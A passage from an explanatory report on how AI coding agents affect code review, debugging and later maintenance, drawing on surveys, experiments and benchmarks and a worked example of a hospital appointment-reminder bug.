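Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, and the estimated change was slightly below zero. Since each developer was producing more code, this suggests that the code reaching users was no worse per line, and perhaps better. Woodruff points out that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that Jira bug reports are a poor substitute for a record of failures in live systems, which the paper does not have. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton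 interviewed did mention outages caused by AI-written commits. That engineer's company now requires a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code.

### The people who do the reading

Hiring may not shorten the queue, because a competent developer can't necessarily review code they don't know. In the Jellyfish data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. The hospital could hire ten developers next month and still have only two people who know that the messaging module checks whether a patient is alive.

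Open-source projects show this pressure clearly because anyone may submit a change, but only a few trusted members can approve one. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa et al., 2025) examines projects owned by Microsoft around June 2021, when GitHub released a preview of Copilot that officially supported only some programming languages. It compares projects written mainly in those languages with projects in other languages, month by month.

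Projects in the supported languages gained code, commits and pull requests, mostly from peripheral contributors. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Submitted changes needed 2.4% more rework to meet the project's standards. The core developers, who knew the projects best, reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the burden of checking had shifted to the experts and displaced their own work. Extra reviewing could plausibly have this effect, but the increase seems too small to explain the drop in output. A core developer who reviewed for ten hours a week would spend about 40 more minutes on 6.5% more reviewing, which could hardly account for losing a fifth of their output unless each review had also become much harder. Core developers may have written less for other reasons, such as newcomers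 doing some of the work. The study also dates from the first version of autocomplete, and it compares programming languages without observing who used Copilot. Agents have since made it far easier to submit a large change to a stranger's project.

Inside companies, code review takes up a substantial part of the week. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites earlier estimates of 6.4 hours a week, reported by open-source developers, and 3.2 hours a week at Google. The median respondent to Newman and colleagues' survey reported six to ten hours, but their sample left out people who never review, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

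In the survey, 56% felt more mentally drained by review than before, and 62% said it felt less like mentoring. One senior developer described being "just a pass through" whose comments went back to a language model instead of teaching a colleague. If fewer juniors learn the code through review, the shortage of qualified reviewers will probably get worse, although none of these studies measured that.

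### Smaller changes and earlier checks

Newman and colleagues asked which remedies developers had used, or seen colleagues use, and which two had helped most.

| Remedy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what the change is for and the decisions behind it | 36% | 26% |
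| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| Teams block changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Managers assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Teams hold meetings or send messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

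These are opinions about what helped, and Newman and colleagues did not measure whether any remedy shortened reviews or caught more faults. The last column also favours remedies that many people have tried, so size limits rank low partly because few teams have them. Respondents picked size limits about 60% as often as they had seen them, close to the rate for self-review, compared with about 14% for meetings.

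Limiting the size of pull requests is the oldest advice on the list. Splitting a thousand-line change into five doesn't reduce the number of lines someone has to read, but it lets the reviewer approve four harmless parts quickly and spend longer on the risky one. However, every pull request has its own tests to run and comments to answer. One interviewee could produce five a day and found that handling the feedback and rerunning the builds took far more work than writing them. Judging by the queue model, a limit relieves reviewers most when it makes authors submit less code in total, and Woodruff accordingly advises developers to generate half as much.

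The two most popular remedies differ because they return the work of reading the code to its author. An author who has read the agent's code can remove obvious faults and explain the purpose of the rest, which leaves less work for the few people qualified to approve it. If the author also submits a specification like those the engineer at Itaú Unibanco prepared, a reviewer can check the change against it instead of guessing what the author wanted.

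Self-review slows the draft. If the hospital's developer needs three hours to read what an agent wrote in one, the team gives up some speed at the start to avoid some delay at the end. This is often worthwhile when a dozen authors are waiting on two qualified reviewers. It isn't worthwhile if authors merely run an AI check and forward the result, as some reviewers already suspect they do. One engineering manager told Newman and colleagues about rerunning the same AI check on coworkers' pull requests to see whether they had done this.

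### AI reviewers

AI created much of the extra reading, so one response is to have AI do the reading too. An AI reviewer reads a pull request, comments on particular lines and may approve the change or ask for corrections. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites GitHub's figures that its Copilot reviewer has done more than 60 million reviews and that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on the platform. Of the 207 open-source projects in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), 46% adopted AI reviewers gradually, 22% moved quickly to reviewers based on language models alone and 32% moved quickly to agents.

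Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 82% had used AI for reviewing, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much AI review a person used or encountered, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. People who had used AI for review at all reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not.

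The most likely reason is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reading code changes could take eight hours a day. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot be used to separate that effect from any relief the tool then gives. Nearly everyone at the company had also encountered AI review in some form, so there were few people without it to compare against.

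Reviewers have to read AI comments as well as the change itself, which probably cancels some of the benefit. Of the respondents who dealt with these comments, 89% checked whether they were valid or relevant. Over half (54%) said AI missed important problems at least half the time, and 53% said its comments were too long or complex at least that often. Respondents most often used AI to understand a change, which may improve a review without shortening it.

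*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company where managers told developers to double their output with AI. AI also took over part of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human reviews also became thinner. Even so, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging and 22% longer overall. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this figure comes from a single company and would not include faults that nobody had found yet.

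In LeadDev's survey, 47% said that their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written, while only 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. An agent reviewing its own code can catch a missing test or a mistyped condition, but it still lacks any information it lacked while writing. For example, if it had no information that the hospital's messages must go through the module that checks for deaths, it has no basis for flagging its own feature for bypassing that module.

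A different model, or a reviewer agent with the team's written rules, might do better. Respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey rated repeated passes and multiple agents among the more useful ways of making AI review accurate, although some interviewees found that the extra agents repeated the same problems. Written rules cover only what somebody has thought to write down. Organisations disagree about the risk. StrongDM, a software company, forbids human review of the code its agents write, while the Debian project, which maintains a widely used version of Linux, requires a person to review every pull request. None of these studies compares the faults an agent misses when reviewing its own work with those a human reviewer misses.

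### Slow review as a safeguard

Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to the large volume of AI code by approving it without reading it properly, but changed that view after seeing Chen and Stratton's results. Firms opened 35.7% more pull requests but finished only 13.7% more tasks, with no increase in reported bugs. Woodruff now thinks review is slow because reviewers are finding faults and sending work back, which would explain the gap between the first two figures. If so, shortening the queue by reading less would release faults that reviewers now catch.

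The increase in comments per change supports this, as does Chen and Stratton's finding, in their August version, that a larger share of changes needed revision. But returned work may not explain the whole gap. Some of the extra pull requests may be one piece of work split into several, some may still be waiting, and some may do things nobody had listed as a task. Tasks might also have grown, so that 13.7% more tasks meant more than 13.7% more software. However, in the August version, Chen and Stratton predicted how long each task would take an engineer and found no sign that tasks became longer.

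Reviewers themselves are less confident that the safeguard is still working. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% said they more often reviewed changes less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee said hurried authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". At the company that told its developers to double their output, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes, and their reviews became less thorough. The typical firm in Chen and Stratton's data seems to have protected review by moving labour into it, but firms under more pressure may not do so.

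That pressure could grow. Chen and Stratton simulate software output up to 2031. If review stays at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off, for much the same reason that Demirer and colleagues found a ceiling when human effort stays fixed. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Both projections depend on coding continuing to get faster, but the difference between them gives managers a strong reason to want quicker approval.

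Smaller changes, better tests and tools that help people understand a change would all make careful review faster. Woodruff fears that companies will instead let models approve code written by models, or set targets for merging time that teams meet by skimming. Both would lower the average time to approval. A manager who sees only that average cannot know whether anyone understood the code until it fails, which may be months later. Someone then has to debug a program that neither its author nor its reviewer has properly read.

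## Debugging code that the developer did not write

Agents have become very good at finding faults in short programs whose behaviour is precisely described. In October 2026, researchers reported that agents found nearly all the faults planted in such programs just by reading the code. Agents do worse when a task depends on subtle differences between parts of a larger program, and reading the code cannot reveal facts that nobody wrote down. A developer who wrote the program by hand usually knows some of those facts, but one who accepted an agent's draft may not. Experiments suggest that people who let AI write their code understand less of it afterwards.

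### A draft with a wrong assumption

Suppose an agent writes the hospital's reminder feature, and this loop at the centre of it runs at six every evening:

```
for appointment in appointments_on(tomorrow):
    if not appointment.reminded:
        send_text(appointment)
        appointment.reminded = True
```

The loop texts every patient who has an appointment tomorrow and has not yet had a reminder. It then marks the appointment so that running the program again that evening does not send a second text. The draft passes the obvious tests. A developer who books herself an appointment for the next day gets one text, even if she runs the program twice. A reviewer would probably approve the draft.

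The reminder code assumes that each record is for one visit on one date. But when a patient at this hospital moves an appointment, the booking system keeps the old record and changes its date. If a patient gets a reminder on Monday and then phones to move Tuesday's appointment to next week, the record is still marked as reminded, so no text goes out before the new date. The fault affects only people who reschedule after their reminder, but it will keep happening because reminders prompt people to reschedule. A few weeks later, a receptionist reports that some patients missed their appointments and say they never got a text.

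### From the complaint to the repair

The developer first has to reproduce the failure on demand, because otherwise she cannot tell whether a repair has worked. Her own test booking doesn't trigger the failure because she never moved it. An agent with access to the records can compare the patients who complained with those who got their texts, and once it finds the pattern it can write a test that fails every time. Somebody still has to know which patients complained and whether the agent may read their records. Somebody also has to know what should have happened, because if the hospital had decided that one text per booking was enough, there would be nothing to repair.

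Next she needs a hypothesis about the cause. The phone company might have dropped some messages, patients might have changed their numbers, or the program might have crashed on certain evenings. An agent can list such causes quickly and check each against the logs. It is likely to do best with causes that are common in other programs, and less well with one that depends on how this hospital moves appointments. A colleague who had worked on the booking system might guess that cause at once. The agent would have to find it in the booking code, if it could see that code and had a reason to look there.

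The fault is hard to locate because every line in the loop does what it appears to do. The failure comes from the second line combined with a line in the booking program that changes the date but not the mark. A good agent would very likely connect the two lines if it had both files, but it could not find the fault from the loop alone.

There are at least two sound repairs. The booking program could clear the mark whenever it changes a date, or the reminder program could store the appointment date and time with each reminder it sends and compare them with the current ones. An agent can write either in minutes, but the choice depends on who is responsible for the booking program, how long a change to it takes to get approved, and whether any other program also moves appointments. Deleting the second line would also make the new test pass, but patients would get two texts whenever the reminder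 program ran twice.

Finally, the developer has to check that the fix broke nothing else. Agents help a great deal with this because they can rerun every test after each edit and search the code for other uses of the mark. But the reception desk might use a spreadsheet that reads the mark directly from the database to list the patients staff should phone. Searching the code would not find the spreadsheet, and nobody is likely to have written a test for it.

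### Naur's argument that the program lives in its authors

The hospital's unwritten facts are an example of what the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur had in mind in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, after the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that having a theory means being able to do certain things, explain them and answer questions about them. A programmer who has this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world outside the program and why the part is the way it is, and can see how to fit a new demand into the existing design.

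Naur thought documents could not fully convey a programmer's understanding of a program. To fit in a new demand, a programmer has to see that it resembles something the program already does, and he held that written rules cannot capture such judgements of similarity.

Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" describes two cases from his own experience. In one, a group of programmers took over a compiler to extend it. They had the full code, ample documentation and advice from the original developers, but they kept proposing patches for things the existing design could already accommodate, which the original developers saw immediately. In the other, people who had worked on a large factory-monitoring system since its design could trace faults mostly from what they knew. Programmers elsewhere, who had the documentation and some training, kept running into problems that the first group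 could solve.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it. He thought a new team could not rebuild the theory from documents alone and would often do better to rewrite the program. Two cases are thin evidence for such a strong conclusion. Companies often hand old code to new people, many of whom learn it well enough to keep it running, though they may be slow and may damage the design in the ways Naur described.

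If an agent wrote the code, it is unclear who has what Naur calls the theory of the program. The developer who asked for the reminders knows what they are for, but she may not know why the draft marks each record instead of comparing dates, or that there was a choice. The agent may have had a reason in its working notes, or it may only have reproduced a common pattern. Unless someone saves the notes, they can't help whoever debugs the program later. Such a program could reach its first release without anyone ever having held its theory.

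There are two reasons to be less pessimistic. A detailed specification, like the ones the engineer at Itaú Unibanco wrote before any agent started coding, records part of the theory in advance. Models can also read a large codebase quickly and answer questions about it, so recovering what can be inferred from the code takes far less effort than it did in 1985. But they can't recover the reasons that exist only in people's heads, which METR linked to slower work with AI in its 2025 trial.

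### What developers understand after using AI

The best-known experiment on this question, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), studied learning rather than work on a developer's own program. Its 52 participants programmed in Python at least weekly, and more than half had seven or more years of coding experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small Trio tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that could produce correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI, covering concepts, code reading and debugging.

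The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. AI did not save a significant amount of time, though everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not finish both.

The largest gap was on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people working without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which gave them practice at debugging. The explanation is plausible, but they did not plan this breakdown in advance and present it as exploratory.

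How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped participants by how they used it. Four people pasted in generated code and finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39% on the quiz. Another four repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code. They took 31 minutes and scored 24%, the slowest time and the lowest score. Seven people asked only conceptual questions and resolved their errors themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions about that code scored highest, at 86%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been better or more motivated programmers to begin with.

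*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but harmed later performance without it, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. It also describes a trial of 211 people in which access to an assistant instead raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among those who used the assistant to explain concepts. Debugging with AI might therefore teach developers a good deal about a program if they ask why it failed as well as how to fix it.

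In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well 54 computer science students understood programs they had built with AI help. The students built a web game like noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. One group had an agent that edited their files. The other had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general help and snippets of a few lines, so they had to write the program themselves. Each student then answered 12 questions about their submitted code, and could see none of it except any snippets in the questions.

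| What the question asked | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they could barely recognise their own code. Guessing would have scored 50% on the question about the two snippets. That question partly tests memory, and people remember a line they typed better than one they clicked to accept. A developer who is debugging can open the file instead of relying on memory. The question about what the code is for is better evidence of a gap in understanding.

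The last row matters most for debugging, because someone tracing a fault has to predict how changing the code will affect what the program does. The two groups did equally well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent still teaches people how a program behaves even if they don't know how it is built. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging, but the two results need not conflict. Shen and Tamkin's participants had to learn a new library, while the students answered questions about a simple game whose behaviour they had watched on screen.

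The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their game, this time with only the chatbot. The groups did about equally well. The researchers estimated that students who had used the agent gained 18 percentage points from starting with better code and lost 20 from understanding it less. The study did not randomly assign understanding, so the second figure could partly reflect differences between students that the background quiz missed. Still, the result suggests that better code can make up for weaker understanding, at least in a small program written within the past hour, though it may make up for less in a twelve-year-old booking system.

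Experienced developers do not always understand their agent's work either. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, watched ten of them add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 67,000 lines, using GitHub Copilot as an agent for up to two and a quarter hours. Automated tests measured how much of the work succeeded. The developers also explained what they had done and how their solutions worked. For the first two tasks, the researchers had three language models grade these explanations, checking the descriptions of how the solutions worked against the code each developer had submitted.

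One developer passed 112 of the 136 tests but scored zero out of 14 for understanding. "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files," this developer said. Another passed 31 tests and scored ten. The two measures agreed for the other eight developers. The four who did well on both spent 1.5% of their time viewing code and about a quarter of it watching the agent work. They also did the most checking of the running application. Understanding a change evidently doesn't require reading every line, although the developers were explaining what they had built that day and nobody asked them to find a fault. The study had ten participants and no comparison group, so it can show that a developer can pass most of the tests without understanding the solution, but not how often that happens.

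### How well agents find faults alone

A developer's weak grasp of the code matters less if an agent can do the debugging, and agents are now close to perfect at one step of it, locating the fault. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on three different models on 610 faulty programs. Each program was a solution to a programming puzzle from the website LeetCode, with a single fault introduced by changing one line, for example by swapping "and" for "or", replacing a plus with a minus, or using the wrong variable. The agents received the puzzle's description and the faulty program, and had to name the line with the fault.

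The agents were right 98.2% to 99.9% of the time without running any code. The models had probably seen many of these puzzles in training, so the researchers also rewrote the programs in ways that kept their behaviour, for example by renaming variables, adding useless code or turning conditions into double negatives. Accuracy on these versions was still 96.7% to 99.9%. In an earlier study that Daxerer and colleagues cite, this kind of rewriting made older models miss 78% of the faults they had found in the original programs.

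The researchers then gave the agents a debugger, a tool that runs a program one step at a time and shows the values inside it, and told them to gather evidence before answering. The two weaker agents found about 60% of the faults they had missed in the rewritten programs, at three to five times the cost. When the debugger was optional, they rarely stepped through the code and instead ran it on a few inputs, which gave them most of the benefit.

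These are very favourable conditions for debugging. The original programs were typically eight to 19 lines long, each came with an exact description of what it should do, and the agent was told that there was one fault on one line. The hospital's developer instead has a complaint that may or may not be a software fault, a large system, and a written request that does not mention moved appointments. The same agents would probably judge her loop correct, since it meets the written request.

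An experiment from Microsoft Research tests a problem closer to the hospital's. In *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) generated 6,840 editing tasks of increasing size in artificial programs. Models that could only read and write text got worse as the tasks grew. Agents built on similar models mostly stayed near perfect, because they could write small scripts to search the code or make the same edit in a hundred places. They did worse only when the number of separate instructions became very large.

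The researchers then designed a task that a script can't easily do. They gave agents two classes, which are bundles of related data and functions, that shared some logic. The agents had to move the shared logic into one place and keep every difference between the two classes. As the classes grew, agents succeeded less often and spent far more effort reading and analysing, though the edits they had to make stayed small. They relied too much on names and had trouble telling apart code that differed by only one line.

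The hospital could easily give an agent this kind of task. Suppose the reminder and billing programs each have a function for tidying up phone numbers. The functions have the same name and nearly the same text, but the billing version treats a row of zeros as a missing number. An agent that merged them because of these similarities might lose that check, and nothing would fail until the program tried to text a patient with no mobile number.

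Both results can hold because the tasks differ. In the LeetCode programs, an agent compares a few lines with a description of the right answer and looks for the one place where they disagree. To merge two classes, it has to work out what each part does, compare many pairs of parts, and decide which differences matter. Finding the faulty line in a short function is like the LeetCode task, but repairing it without breaking code that depends on it is more like merging classes. The merging study also used somewhat older models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so current agents may do better at merging.

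Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel looked for the same pattern in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects. The more often an agent stopped to read and analyse code, the more likely it was to fail. This predicted failure slightly better than the number of lines edited did, but both links were weak, with correlations with success of -0.20 and -0.16. Agents also keep reading when they are stuck, so the extra reading may be a result of difficulty rather than a measure of how much understanding the task needed.

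Newer models still fall well short on large changes to real projects. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which open-source maintainers set the standards for acceptable changes. The tasks cover much more than debugging. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, also reports from its experience with Devin that models struggle to respect unstated constraints. The reminder loop violates a constraint of this kind.

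### Writing that is harder than watching

The evidence does not show that agents are consistently good at writing code and bad at looking after it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that the estimate for 1 August to 18 October was 79% for monitoring training runs, which means watching for problems during the long computations that produce models. It was 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for their users.

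Monitoring resembles the early steps of debugging, in which someone notices that a system is misbehaving and works out what kind of problem it is. Serving code is new writing, yet agents succeeded at it less than a third as often as at monitoring. Serving code has to work within a large existing system and run fast on expensive hardware, and an agent may not find out whether it has succeeded until the code is under heavy load. A failing training run produces clearer signals, such as an error message or a sudden jump in a measurement. This fits Michels and colleagues' view that AI succeeds where someone can easily check the result, whether the task is writing new code or maintaining existing code.

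However, the two percentages come from unmatched tasks. Researchers chose what to hand to agents, and they may have delegated routine monitoring along with their hardest serving problems. OpenAI cautioned that changes in what researchers delegate could affect a related comparison over time. Noticing a problem in a training run also takes less work than repairing it. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the lower figure a 75% failure rate, which overstates the failures because the 75% would include an agent that needed one correction from a researcher.

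### How much debugging AI drafts need

Some AI drafts need debugging before they run at all. Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, gave the same 100 requests for small projects to Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini agent, and asked each for everything needed to run the result on a clean computer. Of the 300 projects, 95 (31.7%) did not run as delivered. Fourteen of those lacked only an outside service such as a database, and the other 81 (27% of all projects) failed for other reasons. Python projects ran 89% of the time and Java projects 44%.

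The usual cause was a mistake in the code, such as a wrong file path or malformed syntax, and missing packages accounted for about a tenth of the failures. A failed project took 15 minutes of manual debugging on average. Spread over all 300 projects, that is about five minutes each, which is little time for a complete first draft. These failures are also the easiest kind to debug, since the program stops at once, usually with an error message. Current agents could probably catch most of them by running the project on a clean machine before handing it over, but the reminder loop would pass this test because it runs without errors on any machine.

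These quieter faults are the ones companies complain about. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes, which concluded that coding agents have sped up writing code and moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo, which sells AI tools for finding the causes of software failures, commissioned the survey and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, but testing it properly would mean timing developers as they debug similar faults in their own code and in code an agent wrote for them. None of the experiments on understanding did this.

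## Experiments on whether AI-written code is harder to change later

After the hospital's developer repairs the reminder loop, she will eventually have to extend it, for example so that patients can cancel by replying to the text. Whether an AI-written draft makes that harder seems to depend on who extends it and whether anyone checks the work in between. In a 2024 experiment, developers working by hand took about as long to extend code written with AI assistants as code written without them. AI agents have done somewhat worse extending agents' code than people's, though the newest models do almost equally well on both if the earlier code is correct. Agents do much worse when they extend a program over many requests and nobody points out their mistakes. In one benchmark, only about half of such programs passed all their tests after 20 requests.

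### Developers extending code written with AI assistants

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) compared how long developers took to add features to code written with and without AI. The experiment ran in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to an existing Java web application. Those who regularly used AI assistants and liked them worked with one, and the others worked without AI. In the second phase, each new participant received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

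People with AI finished the first phase 30.7% faster at the median. In the second phase, code written with AI did not differ significantly from code written without it in how long it took to extend or in the quality of the result. The researchers measured quality by test coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, and by CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls with each pattern known to make code hard to follow. The only hint of a difference was that code habitual AI users had written with an assistant may have ended up with slightly better CodeHealth scores.

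The researchers assigned the solutions at random, so the result is good evidence against a large penalty, but they could have missed a moderate one. Only about half of the 151 people took part in the second phase. Many participants took breaks, and for them the researchers relied mostly on their own estimates of working time. The CodeHealth scores covered the whole application, including files nobody had touched, which would dilute any difference in the new code.

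The result may not carry over to agents, which Borg and colleagues point out came into use after their study. Developers using the assistants of 2024 built features from suggestions and short answers, so they had probably read most of the code, while some people who submit an agent's work have not. Agents can also easily produce more code than a task needs, which the researchers name as a risk for later studies to examine.

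Every developer in the second phase was new to the code, whoever had written it. The experiment therefore also removed an advantage handwritten code often has, that its author is still on the team and holds what Naur called the theory of the program.

### Agents building on agents' code

Agents increasingly make the later changes to a program too. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether how well an agent changes existing code depends on whether a human or an agent wrote it. They used 1,377 tasks from four existing benchmarks, in which an agent has to resolve a written issue in a real project.

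For each task, Patel and colleagues deleted the contents of the functions that the issue concerned, leaving only their names and inputs, and had an agent write them again from a description. They kept the agent's version only if it passed every test that the original code had passed and had not already solved the issue by accident. This gave them two copies of the project that behaved alike under the tests, one with human-written functions and one with agent-written functions. The same model then tried to solve the issue once from each copy. The researchers call these the human-agent and agent-agent conditions, and compare their resolve rates, the share of tasks in which the agent's change passes all the tests.

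The table gives the change in resolve rate, in percentage points, when a model built on agent code instead of human code.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

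Models did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop was GLM 4.7's on SWE-bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. The FeatBench comparison used only 16 tasks, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points reflects a single task and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points reflects two. The Verified and Pro benchmarks are larger, and models did worse on agent code in seven of the eight comparisons there.

The average loss was 4.1 points on bug fixes, 6.3 on new features and 8.2 on refactoring. That order makes sense, since a bug fix may touch only a few lines of code while refactoring involves its structure. But the losses varied widely between models. GPT-5 did slightly better on agent code for both bug fixes and refactoring, while GLM 4.7 lost 15.7 points on refactoring.

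Each model tried each task only once from each copy, and an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next even from identical code. In 454 cases, one of the two attempts succeeded and the other failed. The successful attempt started from human code in 64% of these cases and from agent code in 36%. The split should have been close to even if authorship made no difference, so authorship does seem to matter, though chance probably explains many of the individual cases.

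### Why complexity did not explain the gap

In the later version of their study, Patel and colleagues tested whether more complicated code could explain the different outcomes. They took the cases where outcomes differed and measured the code that the second agent inherited. None of four standard metrics of complexity and length could predict which starting point had failed. An earlier version of the study, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, had reported larger increases in complexity and length for agent code.

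Changes in how the code handled bad input were a better predictor. When the first agent had changed this handling, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high. Suppose the hospital's original function for looking up a mobile number stops with an error when the patient's record has none, while an agent's rewrite might return an empty value. Both versions pass the existing tests. The next request is to list every patient the program could not text. Code that builds the list by collecting errors works with the original function but produces an empty list with the rewrite.

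This accounts for only part of the gap. Using a language model to trace the failures, the researchers found that the altered behaviour was still there after the second change in 86% of cases, but had caused the failed test in only 21%. They have no explanation for about three-quarters of the failures. On agent code alone, failure was also more likely when the second change added more lines than the matching change to human code, and when the task was easier.

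Newer models may have largely closed the gap. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), a paper from Amazon, made a similar comparison with 11 models, most of them released after May 2026. It gave each model the same request starting from the model's own code and from the project developers' code, both of which had already passed all their tests. Success rates averaged one percentage point lower on the model's own code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 95.9% of requests on its own code and 96.5% on the developers'.

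The two results are hard to compare directly. Models completed only about half the requests in most of Patel and colleagues' benchmarks, but about 95% of the easier requests in Cuadron and Gupta's tests, which left little room for a gap to appear. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) also ran the same later tasks on both agents' and developers' code, and concluded that tests starting from developers' code overstate how well agents can maintain code on their own.

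### Agents extending their own programs

Maintenance is a long series of changes, and a test with only one follow-up change gives an early design decision little time to cause trouble. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems with three to eight checkpoints each, for a total of 196 checkpoints. The agent builds the first version from scratch. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of the previous conversation.

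In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic corrections and finally three more languages. If every part of the first version assumes Python, the agent faces a rewrite at the second checkpoint and another at the last. The specifications describe only the inputs and required outputs, so the agent chooses the design, and it never sees the tests.

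Under the strictest scoring, an agent passes a checkpoint only if its program passes all the tests for that checkpoint and every earlier one. None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed 28.1% when tests from earlier checkpoints were excluded, and 66.8% when the scoring counted only behaviour that the specification described or showed explicitly. In most cases, then, the explicitly specified behaviour worked, but the program failed on some less obvious case or broke something that had worked before.

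The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold from the first to the last, even though the changes shrank relative to the program. The number of lines agents changed fell from 97% of the program's length at early checkpoints to about 30% at late ones. The cost probably rose because agents had a larger program to read and test each time. Of the properties that Orlanski and colleagues compared, program length best predicted the cost of the next checkpoint.

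### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code in two ways. They define erosion as the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the separate paths through a function and rises with every "if" or loop. Each function gets a mass, where SLOC is its number of lines:

mass = CC × √SLOC

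erosion = total mass of the functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

Suppose the reminder program has one function of 36 lines with a complexity of 12, and three small ones of nine lines with a complexity of 4. Mass is complexity times the square root of the line count, so the large function has a mass of 12 × 6 = 72 and the small ones 4 × 3 = 12 each. Erosion is the large function's share of the total, 72/108, or 0.67. An agent could let patients cancel by text reply in two ways. If it adds the code to the large function, which grows to 49 lines and a complexity of 15, erosion rises to 105/141, or 0.74. If it writes a fourth small function instead, erosion falls to 72/120, or 0.60.

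Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or copied:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines

The researchers wrote 137 rules for wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once.

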